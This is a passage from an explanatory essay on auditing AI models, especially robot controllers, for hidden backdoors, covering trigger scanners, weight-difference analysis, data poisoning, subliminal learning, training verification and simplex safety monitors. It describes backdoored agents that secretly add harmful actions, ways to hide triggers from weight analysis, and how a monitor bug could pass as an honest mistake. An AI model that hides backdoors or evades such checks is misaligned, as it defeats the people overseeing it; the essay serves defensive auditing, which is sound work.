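4. It tries out the ten best candidates and reports a backdoor if any of them changes the model's behaviour enough.

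The scanner detected 36 of 41 models that researchers had trained to repeat a fixed hostile sentence, and five of six that wrote insecure code when triggered. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but a scanner that wrongly flagged one clean model in five would still have about a 5% chance of clearing all 13. The last step also needs a measure of misbehaviour, and Bullwinkel and colleagues wrote one for each of the two behaviours they had planted. They expect the scanner to have difficulty with triggers that depend on context, and with attackers who train the model to react only to the exact trigger phrase.

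*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) supports that doubt. The backdoor in this experiment responded to a theme, a user's obsession with a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. The researchers let the model write 512 texts freely, and only one was related to the backdoor. Their sampling procedure was simpler than Microsoft's, so the result does not count as a failed replication. Still, memorised text seems to help much less when there is no fixed phrase to leak.

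Some backdoored models occasionally take the harmful action even without the trigger. In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) studied agents that, after a certain date, add a harmful action to the one the user asked for, without telling the user. Standard benchmarks didn't detect the backdoor. But when the researchers made the model choose its words more randomly than usual, one agent took the harmful action in about 1.3% of ordinary requests. At that rate, 300 requests have a 98% chance of exposing it. A second round of training cut the rate to about 0.7%, which lowers the chance to about 86%. The tester needs the weights and a program that recognises a harmful action, but doesn't need to know the trigger.

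White-box methods can also examine a model's internal calculations while it runs, but two studies suggest that looking for something unusual is not enough. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in models with up to 24 billion weights, triggers that make a model switch languages used the parts of the network that normally handle the language in question. A search for unusual components could therefore miss them. *LLM Forensics* (2026) describes internal features that separated prompts with a trigger from other prompts almost perfectly. Switching off many of these features rarely stopped the behaviour, so an auditor who finds a good detector hasn't necessarily found the mechanism. In both studies the researchers knew the trigger in advance.

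### Reading the weights without running the model

Testing a suspect model by running it requires guessing which inputs might trigger a backdoor. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, preprint, November 2026) describes a way to find part of the trigger without running the model. The method applies to fine-tuned models, which someone has trained further from a published base model.

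One of the test models answers questions about capital cities. If a user asks for the capital of Peru and suggests Quito, the model answers Lima. If the question starts with the words "Quartz ledger:", it agrees with the user and answers Quito. Nothing in its normal behaviour reveals this phrase.

The auditor first subtracts the weights of a trusted reference model from those of the suspect. For each group of weights, this leaves a table of changes, ΔW. If the fine-tuning taught the model to react to a particular token, the parts that read this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects it more than other tokens. So the auditor takes the list of numbers x that represents a token at that point in the network, multiplies it by the changes, and measures the length of the result:

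σ(token) = ‖ΔW · x(token)‖

Ranking the tokens by σ doesn't work, because some tokens get a high score after any fine-tuning. Khilar compared two clean models that came from the same base and had nothing else to do with each other, and their scores had a correlation of 0.78. What matters is whether a token scores higher than it normally would. The auditor therefore calculates the same scores for several clean fine-tuned models and uses their mean μ and standard deviation s:

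z(token) = (σ(token) − μ(token)) / s(token)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that "the" scores 9.0 in the suspect model and "ledger" scores 4.0. In clean models, "the" averages 8.8 with a standard deviation of 0.5, and "ledger" averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.3. Then z is 0.4 for "the" and 10 for "ledger", so "ledger" now ranks above "the". In one test on three backdoored models, the method found the trigger in all three with this correction and in none without it.

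For the Quartz ledger model, "ledger" ranked first among 49,152 tokens. An auditor could then run the model on likely phrases containing that word. Khilar fixed the formula before creating the triggers for the main test, which is good practice. The method ranked one of the trigger's tokens first for all 14 ordinary backdoors across two types of model.

Attackers who knew the method could defeat it. One attack kept the backdoor out of the layers that the method examines and filled those layers with harmless changes, and the method then failed on all 16 models. Another trained the model to keep the trigger's score low. It hid both triggers tested, and the backdoors still worked every time without making the models less accurate on ordinary questions. Each trigger still ranked first in at least one part of the network, so a longer list of suspects would have included it, but nobody has measured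 how many false alarms such a list would produce. The method also detects a trace of the backdoor rather than its mechanism. When Khilar restored all the weights that the method examines to their original values, the backdoor still worked 97% of the time.

The models in the main tests had fewer than half a billion weights, and Qwen3-30B has about 60 times as many. Weight analysis may well be less reliable at that size. Khilar quotes the 2026 final report of TrojAI, a research programme of the US intelligence agency IARPA. The programme concluded that weight analysis works best on smaller models that can be compared with reference models, and that it "degrades significantly on large, complex architectures". Khilar also cites a detector that separated poisoned from clean add-ons perfectly for a model with 1.5 billion weights. For a model with 7 billion weights, it rated a poisoned add-on as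 more suspicious than a clean one only 65% of the time, where guessing would achieve 50%.

The method also can't find a backdoor that was already in the original model, because the backdoor would be in both models and disappear in the subtraction. A buyer who suspects a company that fine-tuned Qwen3 can compare its model with Alibaba's original, but the comparison doesn't help a buyer who suspects Alibaba.

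### Language models as readers of weights

AI systems can read source code well enough to find serious flaws, and there is some evidence that they can read weights too. In early November 2026, researchers at MIT reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could tell what small networks were for from their raw weights. Within days, Goworek, Hickey and colleagues (2026) repeated this at the Alan Turing Institute, in *Replicating and Extending Weight-Space Programming*. In all 12 attempts, Astra correctly named the game that a network played. It did no better than chance when the researchers shuffled the weights, so its answers depended on the weights themselves.

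Astra got most of its information from the first layer, where each weight corresponds to a known square of the game board. The Turing researchers trained a network to play Whac-A-Mole, in which the player hits moles that pop out of holes. Astra located all nine holes and named the game, but it wrongly reported that the player collects moles by stepping on them and avoids the action that hits them. For a safety audit, knowing what an action does matters more than knowing the layout of the board.

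They then asked Astra to identify the bad model in a pair from the weights alone, without running any code.

| Which of the two is bad? | Astra's correct answers | Expected from guessing |
|---|---|---|
| Language model poisoned throughout its training | 10 of 10 | 5 |
| Language model poisoned by extra training afterwards | 7 of 10 | 5 |
| Adapter that makes a model lie or run a scam | 23 of 32 | 16 |
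| Adapter with a backdoor, high reasoning effort | 13 of 32 | 16 |
| Adapter with a backdoor, extra-high reasoning effort | 17 of 32 | 16 |

An adapter is a small set of extra weights that changes how a model behaves. Guessing would get at least seven out of ten right 17% of the time, so the second row is weak evidence of detection. The chance of guessing at least 23 out of 32 is about 1%, so Astra did detect something about the malicious adapters. It did no better than chance on backdoored adapters, which are the closest to what a robot owner would worry about. Astra never found a trigger or described the malicious behaviour in any of these tests. Even when it got all ten right, the traces it identified as the trigger probably came from the gibberish the poisoned model had learned to produce.

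These pairs also made the task easier than real auditing, because Astra knew that one of the two was bad. An owner has one model and doesn't know whether anything is wrong with it. Claude Opus 5.5 faced those conditions in the radiotherapy test, and mostly couldn't confirm that the healthy networks had nothing wrong with them. But Goworek and colleagues didn't let Astra run analysis programs, which might have helped a lot, and they did the work in a three-day sprint.

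Some networks are easy to read. Astra can write the weights of a game-playing network by working out a strategy and translating it into numbers. When Goworek and colleagues gave such a network to Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, each turned it back into a short Python program, and both programs chose the same move as the network in all 49,189 game positions tested. But nobody knows a simple set of rules for recognising handwritten digits, and the networks Astra wrote for that task were right only about half the time, while an ordinary trained network reached 97%. Training is most useful for tasks that people can't write down as rules, and networks trained for such tasks are the hardest to turn back into rules.

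### Backdoors that no practical test can find

Better tools might solve many of these problems, but for some networks there is a mathematical argument that no practical tool can detect a hidden backdoor. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) describes a customer who pays a company to train a classifier, a network that sorts inputs into categories such as "approve" and "refuse". It shows that a dishonest company can add a backdoor that lets it change the classification of any input by altering the input slightly.

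The white-box version of their theorem concerns a customer who has everything, including all the weights and the training data. Let T be any test that outputs 1 if it judges the network to be backdoored, and let n be the length of the company's secret key. If T runs in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of n, then

|P(T outputs 1 for a backdoored network) − P(T outputs 1 for a clean one)| ≤ negl(n)

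where negl(n) is a quantity that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other fixed power. With a long enough key, every practical test therefore accuses clean and backdoored networks almost equally often. This is a different obstacle from Rice's theorem, which rules out a checker for all programs but allows people to settle individual cases.

The theorem covers two-layer networks in which the first layer consists of random numbers and training adjusts only the second. The dishonest company draws the "random" numbers so that they contain a hidden regularity, which only someone with the key can exploit. The proof also assumes that no efficient program can find such regularities. Cryptographers believe this is true of the problems the proof relies on, one of which is closely related to a problem underlying some modern encryption, but nobody has proved it.

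A second version of the theorem applies to any network, but only when customers can run the network without seeing its weights. The backdoor contains a hidden check for a digital signature, so it responds only to inputs that carry a valid one. Without the secret key, a tester can't realistically find even one input on which the clean and backdoored networks differ. Somebody who read the weights might notice the check.

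Neither version covers language models, which train all their layers, so the theorem doesn't show that anyone could hide a backdoor of this strength in Qwen3. But Khilar cites work from 2026 that extends undetectable backdoors to trained image-recognition networks. Khilar also cites a proof by Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa that for some deep networks, even an auditor with unlimited computing power couldn't detect the backdoor.

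Kaneko (2026), in *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic*, argues that attackers who install a backdoor in the ordinary way can't get this kind of protection. The ordinary way is to add examples to the training data, some with the trigger and the bad response, and others without the trigger and with a normal response. The argument is short:

1. The attacker has a secret rule that decides which inputs are triggers, and labels a number of examples with it, say 10,000.
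2. Training on these examples produces a model that also reacts correctly to new triggers, otherwise the backdoor would be useless.
3. So the training procedure has learned the secret rule from 10,000 labelled examples.
4. A defender who has 10,000 labelled examples of the same kind can run the same procedure and learn the rule equally well.

A rule that is too hard for the defender to learn is also too hard for the attacker's model to learn, so the attack fails. Kaneko tested this on four language models with 7 to 9 billion weights, using sequences of 16 numbers as inputs. When the secret rule depended on one position in the sequence, the attacker's models classified 86% to 94% of new inputs correctly, and the defender's classified 85% to 93% correctly. When the rule mixed all 16 positions in a secret way, both were right about 50% of the time, no better than guessing. The attacker's models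 had memorised most of their training examples but learned nothing they could apply to new ones.

This result is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The defender needs labelled examples of the trigger, and someone inspecting a new robot that has always behaved well has none. Kaneko says that finding those examples is a separate problem. One experiment relied on an existing search method to find them by running the backdoored model. This worked well for triggers of one or two phrases, but most attempts failed when ten phrases had to appear together. The proof also doesn't cover an attacker who writes a backdoor directly into the weights or, like the dishonest company, manipulates the random numbers used in training.

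Khilar's 14 recovered triggers are consistent with this, since ordinary fine-tuning had installed all of them. Whether that is reassuring depends on how a particular model got its weights, and a user who has only the weights can't tell whether they came from honest training, poisoned examples or someone editing them by hand.

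## What do the training data and training code add?

Weights contain no record of how the developer arrived at them. When OpenAI's models began to mention goblins and gremlins in unrelated answers, the company traced the habit to a reward signal used to train ChatGPT's "Nerdy" personality. That personality produced 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of all mentions of goblins, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*. OpenAI could find the cause because it had the training records. An outsider with only the weights could have confirmed that the models mentioned goblins too often, but probably could not have found out why.

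Test scores are also hard to interpret without the training data. If a test's questions were in the data, a model may score well by reproducing memorised answers. Willison (2025), in *Olmo 3 is a fully open LLM*, quotes a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) who mentions hints of this in the Qwen models' results on mathematics tests. Alibaba hasn't published Qwen's training data, so outsiders can't check whether it contains the test questions. Customers would have the same doubt about a robot maker that reported a perfect score on a public set of safety scenarios without publishing its training data.

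The weights don't show whether the developer followed the training recipe it describes. A company may claim that it removed all violent material before training, but its weights would look just as plausible if it hadn't.

### What fully open developers release

*Olmo 3* (2025) lists what Ai2 published with its models of 7 and 32 billion weights. The list includes the data for each stage of training, the training code, the programs that cleaned and mixed the data, the training logs and a tool for removing test questions from the data. Ai2 also publishes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights saved during training. Ai2 released its newest language models, five small ones called Olmicro, on 30 November 2026. Its *Introducing Olmicro* reports 1,707 checkpoints across the five, mostly 1,000 training steps apart.

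The Swiss counterpart is Apertus, from the universities EPFL and ETH Zurich and the national supercomputing centre CSCS. *Apertus*, a notice about the first version, mentions documentation and source code for the training process and datasets, as well as weights with intermediate checkpoints. CSCS (2026) dates version 1.5, which can also process images and audio, to 24 July 2026. EPFL's *Apertus 1.5* (2026) again promises insight into the training data and code, under a licence that allows commercial use.

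Some releases include training data but build on a model that is not fully open. *Project Greenhouse* (2026) gives the example of DR Tulu, a search agent. Its developers published how they trained the agent, but they started from an open-weight model whose original training data and recipe are not fully available. If that model already had a backdoor, someone could read everything published about DR Tulu's own training and find no sign of it.

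### Tracing an answer back to the data

OLMoTrace, a free tool from Ai2, searches a model's training data for passages that also appear word for word in the model's answer. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which the model OLMo wrote that Seattle's Space Needle "was built for the 1962 World Fair". The tool highlighted the sentence and listed training documents that contain the same words. Readers can usually open a document's source web page and judge whether to believe it.

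For one of the models, OLMoTrace searches 3.2 billion documents containing 4.6 trillion tokens in about 4.5 seconds per answer. It can do this because Ai2 sorted the text in advance. The result is like copying out the training text from every possible starting point and putting the copies in alphabetical order, except that the index stores only the starting points. A program can find any phrase in this list by repeatedly halving it, which takes about 42 steps for 4.6 trillion entries. OLMoTrace finds the longest matches, keeps those with the rarest combinations of words, and ranks the documents by how well they fit the conversation.

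Willison found the results disappointing. When he asked Olmo 3 for a short biography of himself, it incorrectly wrote that he had co-founded the AI company Cohere and worked at Anthropic. None of the documents OLMoTrace highlighted related to him. One matched only because it described another man as "a software engineer and entrepreneur". The Decoder's *Everyone can now trace language model outputs back to their training data* reports a more useful case, in which the tool traced a model's false statement about its knowledge cutoff to examples in the fine-tuning data.

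Exact matching also fails when a model rephrases what it learned. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) found that renaming variables made OLMoTrace ineffective on passages of code longer than 15 tokens. Liu and colleagues warn that even an exact match doesn't show that the document caused the answer.

### From matching words to finding causes

Researchers can test whether certain examples caused a behaviour by changing those examples, retraining the model and checking whether the behaviour changes. Xiao and Aranguri (2026) did this in *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* for OLMo 2's preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of better and worse answers. They found that this stage had made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests with a distracting extra instruction attached. Retraining the model without the examples they suspected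 reduced this behaviour by 63%, and retraining it with the better and worse answers swapped in those examples reduced it by 78%.

Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models, did similar work on Olmo 3. In some of the published pairs, the preferred answer complied with a harmful request and the rejected one didn't (Ai2, 2026). Goodfire also found that preference training had made the model more willing to write fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and kill the fish, a change that testers would be unlikely to look for.

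Rosser and Lee, in *data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, had much less success. They fine-tuned Olmo 3 on about 25,000 examples and picked seven habits of the resulting model, such as telling users that their feelings are valid. For each habit, they removed the 10% of examples that seemed most responsible and trained again. This mostly worked no better than removing examples at random, except for the habit of refusing harmful requests. Fewer than 0.2% of the examples contained wording like "your feelings are valid", so removing 10% should have been more than enough. Most of the habits appeared even in a model they fine-tuned only on coding problems.

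They think the model had probably picked up these habits earlier in training, and that almost any fine-tuning as an assistant brings them out. The same methods did work when Rosser and Lee planted a problem in the data. They mixed 6,000 examples of risky financial advice with 6,000 harmless ones, and an AI judge found 97% of the bad examples. Removing the examples it flagged eliminated the resulting misbehaviour. This test is closer to what an auditor looking for sabotage would face, but half the data was bad, and a competent saboteur would use a far smaller share.

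### What an open robot release contains

Palma says that LeRobot publishes models, datasets, learning software and reference hardware, and most recently a blueprint for a robot that folds T-shirts. One of its models is SmolVLA, a network with 450 million weights that turns camera images and a written instruction into arm movements (Shukor, Aubakirova and colleagues, *SmolVLA*, 2025). The weights, the training code and the robot recordings used for training are all public. The recordings come from nearly 500 datasets that LeRobot users uploaded and contain about 10 million frames.

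At 30 frames a second, that is about 93 hours of video from one camera, which one person could watch in three weeks, so checking the data for this part of a robot's training is realistic. However, SmolVLA's image-processing part comes from SigLIP, which Google trained on a private collection of images. LeRobot also distributes π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence, whose weights are public but whose training recordings are mostly private.

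Ai2 trained MolmoBot entirely in simulation. MolmoBot builds on a public collection of more than 230,000 indoor scenes, according to The Decoder's *Ai2 releases new robotics models trained entirely in simulation*. An auditor can use such a collection to decide what to test. For example, if none of the scenes contains a staircase, the auditor should test the robot on stairs in a laboratory before anyone uses it in a home.

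Fully open models aren't necessarily worse for this kind of work. In December 2026, Ai2 released the weights, data and code for Molmo 3, a model for understanding images. Enter.co's *Molmo 3, la IA que supera a Gemini y GPT-6* reports that a robot controller built on the smaller version succeeded in 28.7% of attempts at a difficult simulated test, compared with 16.3% for one built on a Qwen model of similar size. Ai2 made these measurements itself, and both success rates are far too low for a robot used in a home.

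### The least an auditor needs

An auditor can test a model's behaviour with much less than a full release. Peng and Jagadeesan Nair (2026) tested neural networks that calculate how much power each generator in an electricity grid should supply (*Metamorphic testing of learned AC optimal power flow surrogates reveals representation dependence*). They described the same grid in different ways, for example by renumbering its parts, and checked whether the answer stayed the same. All 17 systems failed on at least six of the 13 kinds of change.

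Of the 17 networks that Peng and Jagadeesan Nair tested, only two were released as trained models. They tested the other 15 with random weights, which is all an auditor can do with only source code and a training recipe. To test learned behaviour, they also needed the trained weights, the exact preprocessing, the normalisation statistics, the input order and a program that runs the whole path from a grid file to an answer. They used this access to trace failures in one of the released models to problems in the preprocessing, including an indexing bug.

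A test of a robot's network can be meaningless without the normalisation statistics from its training data. Suppose the software subtracts the training average, 2 metres, from each distance and divides the result by the standard deviation, 1 metre, before passing it to the network. A child half a metre away becomes −1.5. An auditor who doesn't have these statistics and enters 0.5 is testing the network's response to a child 2.5 metres away. If the robot drives on, the auditor will report a fault that it doesn't have.

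Switching between two versions of preprocessing software can change a model's error even when the versions are supposed to be equivalent. In one experiment, Peng and Jagadeesan Nair kept the weights the same and changed only the software that performed one mathematical step of the preprocessing. The average error rose from 0.013 to 0.089, about sevenfold.

Their minimum list was written for power grids, but it carries over to a robot arm fairly easily:

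| What the developer publishes | What this would mean for a robot arm |
|---|---|
| The exact weights and a fixed software environment that runs them | The file on the robot, its hash and the version of every library |
| Input conventions | The order of the joints, degrees or radians, and the normalisation statistics |
| Output conventions | Which number moves which motor, and in what unit |
| What the training covered | The rooms, objects and robot bodies in the recordings |
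| Claims of consistency | For example, that moving the camera slightly makes no difference |
| A worked example | One camera image, the numbers the network receives and the commands it returns |

Peng and Jagadeesan Nair would also accept a hosted service that runs a fixed version of the model instead of the weights. The list includes information about what the training covered but not the training data, so it is enough to find out what a model does but not why.

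### A few bad documents among billions

Willison notes that Olmo 3's main training mix has 5.9 trillion tokens. At three quarters of a word per token and 250 words a minute, one person would need about 34,000 years to read it without a break. Publishing the data therefore doesn't mean anyone has read more than a tiny fraction of it.

That fraction matters because an attacker can plant a backdoor with very few documents. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained models with between 600 million and 13 billion weights on data that included poisoned documents, which were meant to make the models write gibberish after a trigger phrase. About 250 of these documents were enough at every size, although the largest model saw more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

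| | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | 12 billion tokens | 260 billion tokens |
| 250 poisoned documents (about 420,000 tokens) | 0.0035% of the data | 0.00016% of the data |

250 planted documents would be one in 12.7 million of the 3.2 billion that OLMoTrace searches. The same number might not work on every larger model or for a behaviour more complicated than producing gibberish, but an attacker could also plant many more.

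An AI system could read all of this data, but it would also raise false alarms. If it wrongly flagged one clean document in 10,000, an auditor would have to find the 250 bad documents among about 316,000 harmless ones. The search is much easier with a clue, such as a suspicious word. Khilar's method for reading weights can produce one, such as "ledger", and an index like OLMoTrace's could then list the documents that contain it within seconds. Published data and weights are therefore more useful together than separately, provided the published data includes the poison.

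### Traits that pass through unrelated data

Some training examples carry a trait that nobody would notice by reading them. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) instructed a language model to love owls and had it write lists of numbers. They threw out every answer that contained anything but numbers and trained a second model on the rest. The second model named the owl as its favourite animal about 60% of the time, up from 12% before the training. Harmful tendencies spread in the same way, even after the researchers had removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666.

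The effect depends on both models having started from the same or nearly the same base model, and it mostly disappeared when they started from different ones. Cloud and colleagues offer a mathematical reason. If two networks start with identical weights and the first network's weights then change slightly, a small training step that makes the second imitate the first on any input also moves the second's weights in the direction of that change, or at least not away from it. The lists of numbers don't encode owls in a way that another kind of model could pick up.

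Developers often use one model to write training examples for another, so an auditor needs to know which model wrote them and which base model it came from. For example, a robot maker might fine-tune Qwen3 on instructions written by another version of Qwen3. The auditor could not rule out a trait inherited from that version just by reading the instructions, but could examine the model that wrote them.

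### Checking the recipe by following it

The most direct way to check a training recipe is to repeat it, which takes as much computing as the original training. Ai2 reports that the smallest Olmicro model, with 275 million weights, takes about a day to pretrain on one computer with eight Nvidia B300 processors. The largest, with 2.7 billion weights, takes about a week on 16 such computers, or some 21,500 processor-hours. Repeating a robot maker's own fine-tuning may take much less computing. Hugging Face estimates that adapting SmolVLA to a new task takes about four hours on a single processor.

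Retraining rarely gives identical weights, because of the same rounding differences that make a model's answers vary between computers. Each training step starts from the weights the previous step produced, so small differences can grow. Comparing hashes works well for binaries but is useless when the weights differ in this way. Comparing the models' behaviour is also little help in finding a hidden trigger.

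A buyer who pays to retrain the model from the published data and code can use the new copy instead of the developer's. The new copy won't contain anything the developer added outside that process, such as weights edited by hand, but it will still have whatever behaviour it learned from the published data. The buyer also has to repeat the safety tests, because the original results were for a different set of weights.

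Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, looked for something cheaper. They use the term proof-of-training-data for any procedure that lets a developer convince a verifier that certain data produced certain weights. Their version works roughly like this:

1. The developer saves checkpoints during training and commits to them, to the order of the data and to the random seed, the number from which the program generates its random choices.
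2. The verifier picks a few pairs of neighbouring checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks that the result is close to the second checkpoint.
3. The verifier also tests how well each checkpoint fits the data that supposedly came just before it. Models fit recent examples unusually well for a while, so a checkpoint without this trace suggests that the developer used something else.

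Fixing the seed in advance would also make it harder for a company to hide a backdoor in its "random" numbers, as the dishonest company in the previous section did.

Olmicro's checkpoints would suit the second step. There are about 340 per model on average, so repeating the training in ten of the intervals between checkpoints would take roughly 3% of the computation of a full run. But if somebody had slipped 250 poisoned documents into a single interval, the verifier would have only about a 3% chance of choosing it. Even if the verifier did choose that interval, the documents might change the weights by less than the margin allowed for rounding.

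Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed that margin in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*. The developer calculates with extra digits and records which way it rounded whenever another processor might round differently. An auditor who repeats the training with the same rounding gets exactly the same weights, even on a different type of processor. They demonstrated this with the 117-million-weight version of GPT-2, a language model from 2019. Qwen3-30B is about 250 times as large. Choi and colleagues also ran their main experiments on GPT-2.

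Proof-of-training-data is still mostly a research method. A verifier has nothing to sample if the developer kept no checkpoints or logs, so a robot maker would have to plan for the check before it starts training.

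## Can the part that must be trusted be made small enough to check?

A robot maker can also limit what the large model can make the machine do, instead of trying to read the model. A safety monitor is a small separate program that sits between the model and the motors and blocks any command that breaks a rule. It applies the same rules to every command, so if someone has planted a backdoor in the model, the monitor can block a forbidden command without detecting the trigger. A person checking the robot might then have to read only a few hundred lines of code, which is far more realistic than making sense of 30 billion weights.

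### A simple controller behind a complex one

The usual design is the simplex architecture, which the computer scientist Lui Sha and his colleagues developed in the 1990s. In *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns*, Sha explains the principle with a sorting program. Suppose engineers have a fast program that is too complicated to verify, and a slow one they have proved correct. They let the fast program rearrange the list, but not add, remove or change any item. When it finishes, a short check goes through the list once to see whether it is in order. If it isn't, or if the fast program takes too long, the slow program sorts the list. The result is always correct, even if the fast program's author was malicious.

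A robot needs a different check, because nobody can undo a command after the arm has hit someone. Simplex therefore has three parts:

1. A complex controller, such as a neural network, normally runs the machine.
2. A safe controller can do much less, perhaps only brake, but is simple enough to verify.
3. A decision module examines the state of the machine and the complex controller's command. If the command could lead to a state from which the safe controller can't recover, the module switches to the safe controller.

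Engineers have to verify the safe controller and the decision module. The complex controller can be anything, and *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives a human pilot as an example. Sha's practical example is the Boeing 777, whose normal flight software is new and complex. The backup uses control rules that had been in service on the 747 for over 25 years. The normal software is supposed to keep the aircraft within the range where the backup can keep it stable.

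Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2025), in *The Use of the Simplex Architecture to Enhance Safety*, applied the design to neural networks that balanced a pole on a rotating arm and drove a small rover. The backup can catch the pole only within a certain range of angles and speeds, so the monitor has to switch to it before the pole leaves that range. They could calculate this safe range for the pole, but the rover's surroundings were too complicated for that, so they set limits on its speed and its distance from obstacles.

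Choosing when to switch is the hard part. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) explains that conditions calculated in advance are quick to check but can be too cautious, which reduces use of the better controller. A monitor that calculates them while the machine is running can allow more use of that controller, but it may not finish in time. Nesti and colleagues add that switching back and forth can itself make a machine unstable.

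Simplex also needs its backup controller to be safe. A robot arm bolted to a table can usually brake. A Unitree G1 falls over without its motion program, possibly onto someone nearby, so the safe action is to stop walking and keep its balance. Only Unitree's closed program on PC1 does that, so OpenMind could publish a readable monitor for the G1 and still depend on a backup that nobody outside Unitree can read.

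### A distance rule in five lines

The best-known rule of this kind comes from factories where people and robots share a workspace. The robot must stop before a person can reach it, so the monitor needs to know the smallest distance at which stopping is still possible. ISO/TS 15066, a technical specification from 2016, gives a formula for it. According to Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics*, the formula is now in a mandatory annex of the standard ISO 10218-2:2025. Himmelsbach, Wendt and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Machine Differentiation in Speed and Separation Monitoring for Improved Efficiency*, set it out as

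S_p = S_h + S_r + S_s + C + Z_d + Z_r

Suppose a person walks at 1.6 metres per second towards a robot that is moving at 1.0 metre per second. The robot takes 0.1 seconds to react and another 0.3 seconds to stop.

| Term | What it stands for | Metres |
|---|---|---|
| S_h | How far the person walks while the robot reacts and stops: 1.6 × (0.1 + 0.3) | 0.64 |
| S_r | How far the robot moves before it starts to brake: 1.0 × 0.1 | 0.10 |
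| S_s | How far the robot moves while braking | 0.15 |
| C | How far a hand can reach into the sensor's field before the sensor detects it | 0.10 |
| Z_d + Z_r | Uncertainty about the positions of the person and the robot | 0.10 |
| S_p | Protective separation distance | 1.09 |

Comparing the current distance with the robot's braking distance alone would not be enough, because the person keeps walking while the robot brakes. In this example, the person's movement accounts for more than half of the total. With these fixed values, the core of the monitor takes five lines of Python:

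```
needed = 1.6 * (0.1 + 0.3) + 1.0 * 0.1 + 0.15 + 0.10 + 0.10
if distance > needed:
    speed = min(1.0, requested_speed)
else:
    speed = 0
```

The third line keeps the robot from going faster than the formula assumes. A programmer can check all this in a minute, but could still miss what happens when the scanner breaks. A broken scanner may return a special value that means "not a number", and comparing any number with it gives "false". This code then stops the robot. If the code instead stopped the robot when the distance was 1.09 metres or less and otherwise let it drive, a robot with a broken scanner would keep driving. An entrant in the Underhanded C Contest could easily pass that off as an honest mistake.

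Real monitors often slow the robot down before stopping it. *Data-Driven Configuration of Protective Separation Zones in Collaborative Robot Cells* (2026) increases the robot's speed linearly with a person's distance, from zero at the edge of an inner field to normal at the edge of an outer one. If the edges were 1.09 and 2.09 metres from the robot, it would move at half speed when someone was 1.59 metres away.

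Someone checking the monitor has to check the numbers as well as the code. The value of 1.6 metres per second is for a walking adult. A child running at 3 metres per second covers 1.2 metres in the 0.4 seconds this robot needs to stop, and would reach the robot while it was still moving. *Distributed Virtual Model Control for Scalable Human-Robot Collaboration in Shared Workspace* (2026) assumes only 0.8 metres per second because the workspace was small, and calculates a distance of about 0.35 metres. With 1.6 metres per second, the same calculation gives 0.53 metres.

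For a humanoid, the stopping time is the difficult number. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (2026) points out that it depends on the balancing program and on where the robot is in its stride, and therefore presents its distance as a worst-case bound and not as a certified value. If the robot in the example needed a full second to stop safely, it would travel about half a metre while braking, and the required distance would rise to 2.56 metres. In a small kitchen, such a robot could hardly move while anyone else was there. (The standard's authors didn't have kitchens in mind. Hartmann and colleagues note that its companion for robot manufacturers, ISO 10218-1, excludes consumer products for the home and service robots that interact with the public.)

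### What the rule has to know

The five lines are useless without a reliable value for the distance. Himmelsbach and colleagues list laser scanners, cameras, pressure-sensitive floors and an electrically sensitive skin for the robot that detects objects only within two to five centimetres. A horizontally mounted scanner measures distances in one plane, so it may miss an arm that reaches over that plane.

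These sensors mostly can't distinguish a person from a delivery cart, so the robot also stops for the cart. Himmelsbach and colleagues consider this inefficient and propose thermal cameras to recognise people, so that the robot could keep a smaller distance from machines. Unlike a monitor that treats every object as a person, one that relies on these cameras could mistake a person for a cart and let the robot come too close, because clothing and helmets hide much of a person's heat.

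*Analysis of Deep-Learning Methods in an ISO/TS 15066–Compliant Human–Robot Safety Framework* describes a system that uses neural networks to locate people, so that the robot can work faster when they are far enough away. The rule that links speed to distance stays small, but its input comes from a trained model, which might have a blind spot or even a backdoor. Each improvement in efficiency can enlarge the part that people have to trust, so a maker who advertises a five-line safety rule should also say how the robot measures distance.

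### openpilot

A published monitor already runs in many private cars. The company comma.ai develops openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system that owners add to ordinary cars. It steers and, in most supported models, controls the speed. A neural network plans the car's path from camera images. Its commands reach the car through a separate microcontroller, a small computer on a chip, which runs comma.ai's published safety code. The code is in C, and the rules for one brand of car take only a few hundred lines.

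The safety code blocks commands that exceed fixed limits. It typically limits openpilot's acceleration to 2 metres per second squared and its braking to 3.5. It also limits how hard the system can steer and how quickly the steering can change. If the driver presses the brake pedal or the cancel button, the microcontroller stops passing on openpilot's commands. comma.ai's safety document says that the driver must be able to take over immediately, and that the car must not change its path too quickly for the driver to react. According to the document, moving the car one metre sideways takes at least 0.9 seconds of maximum steering.

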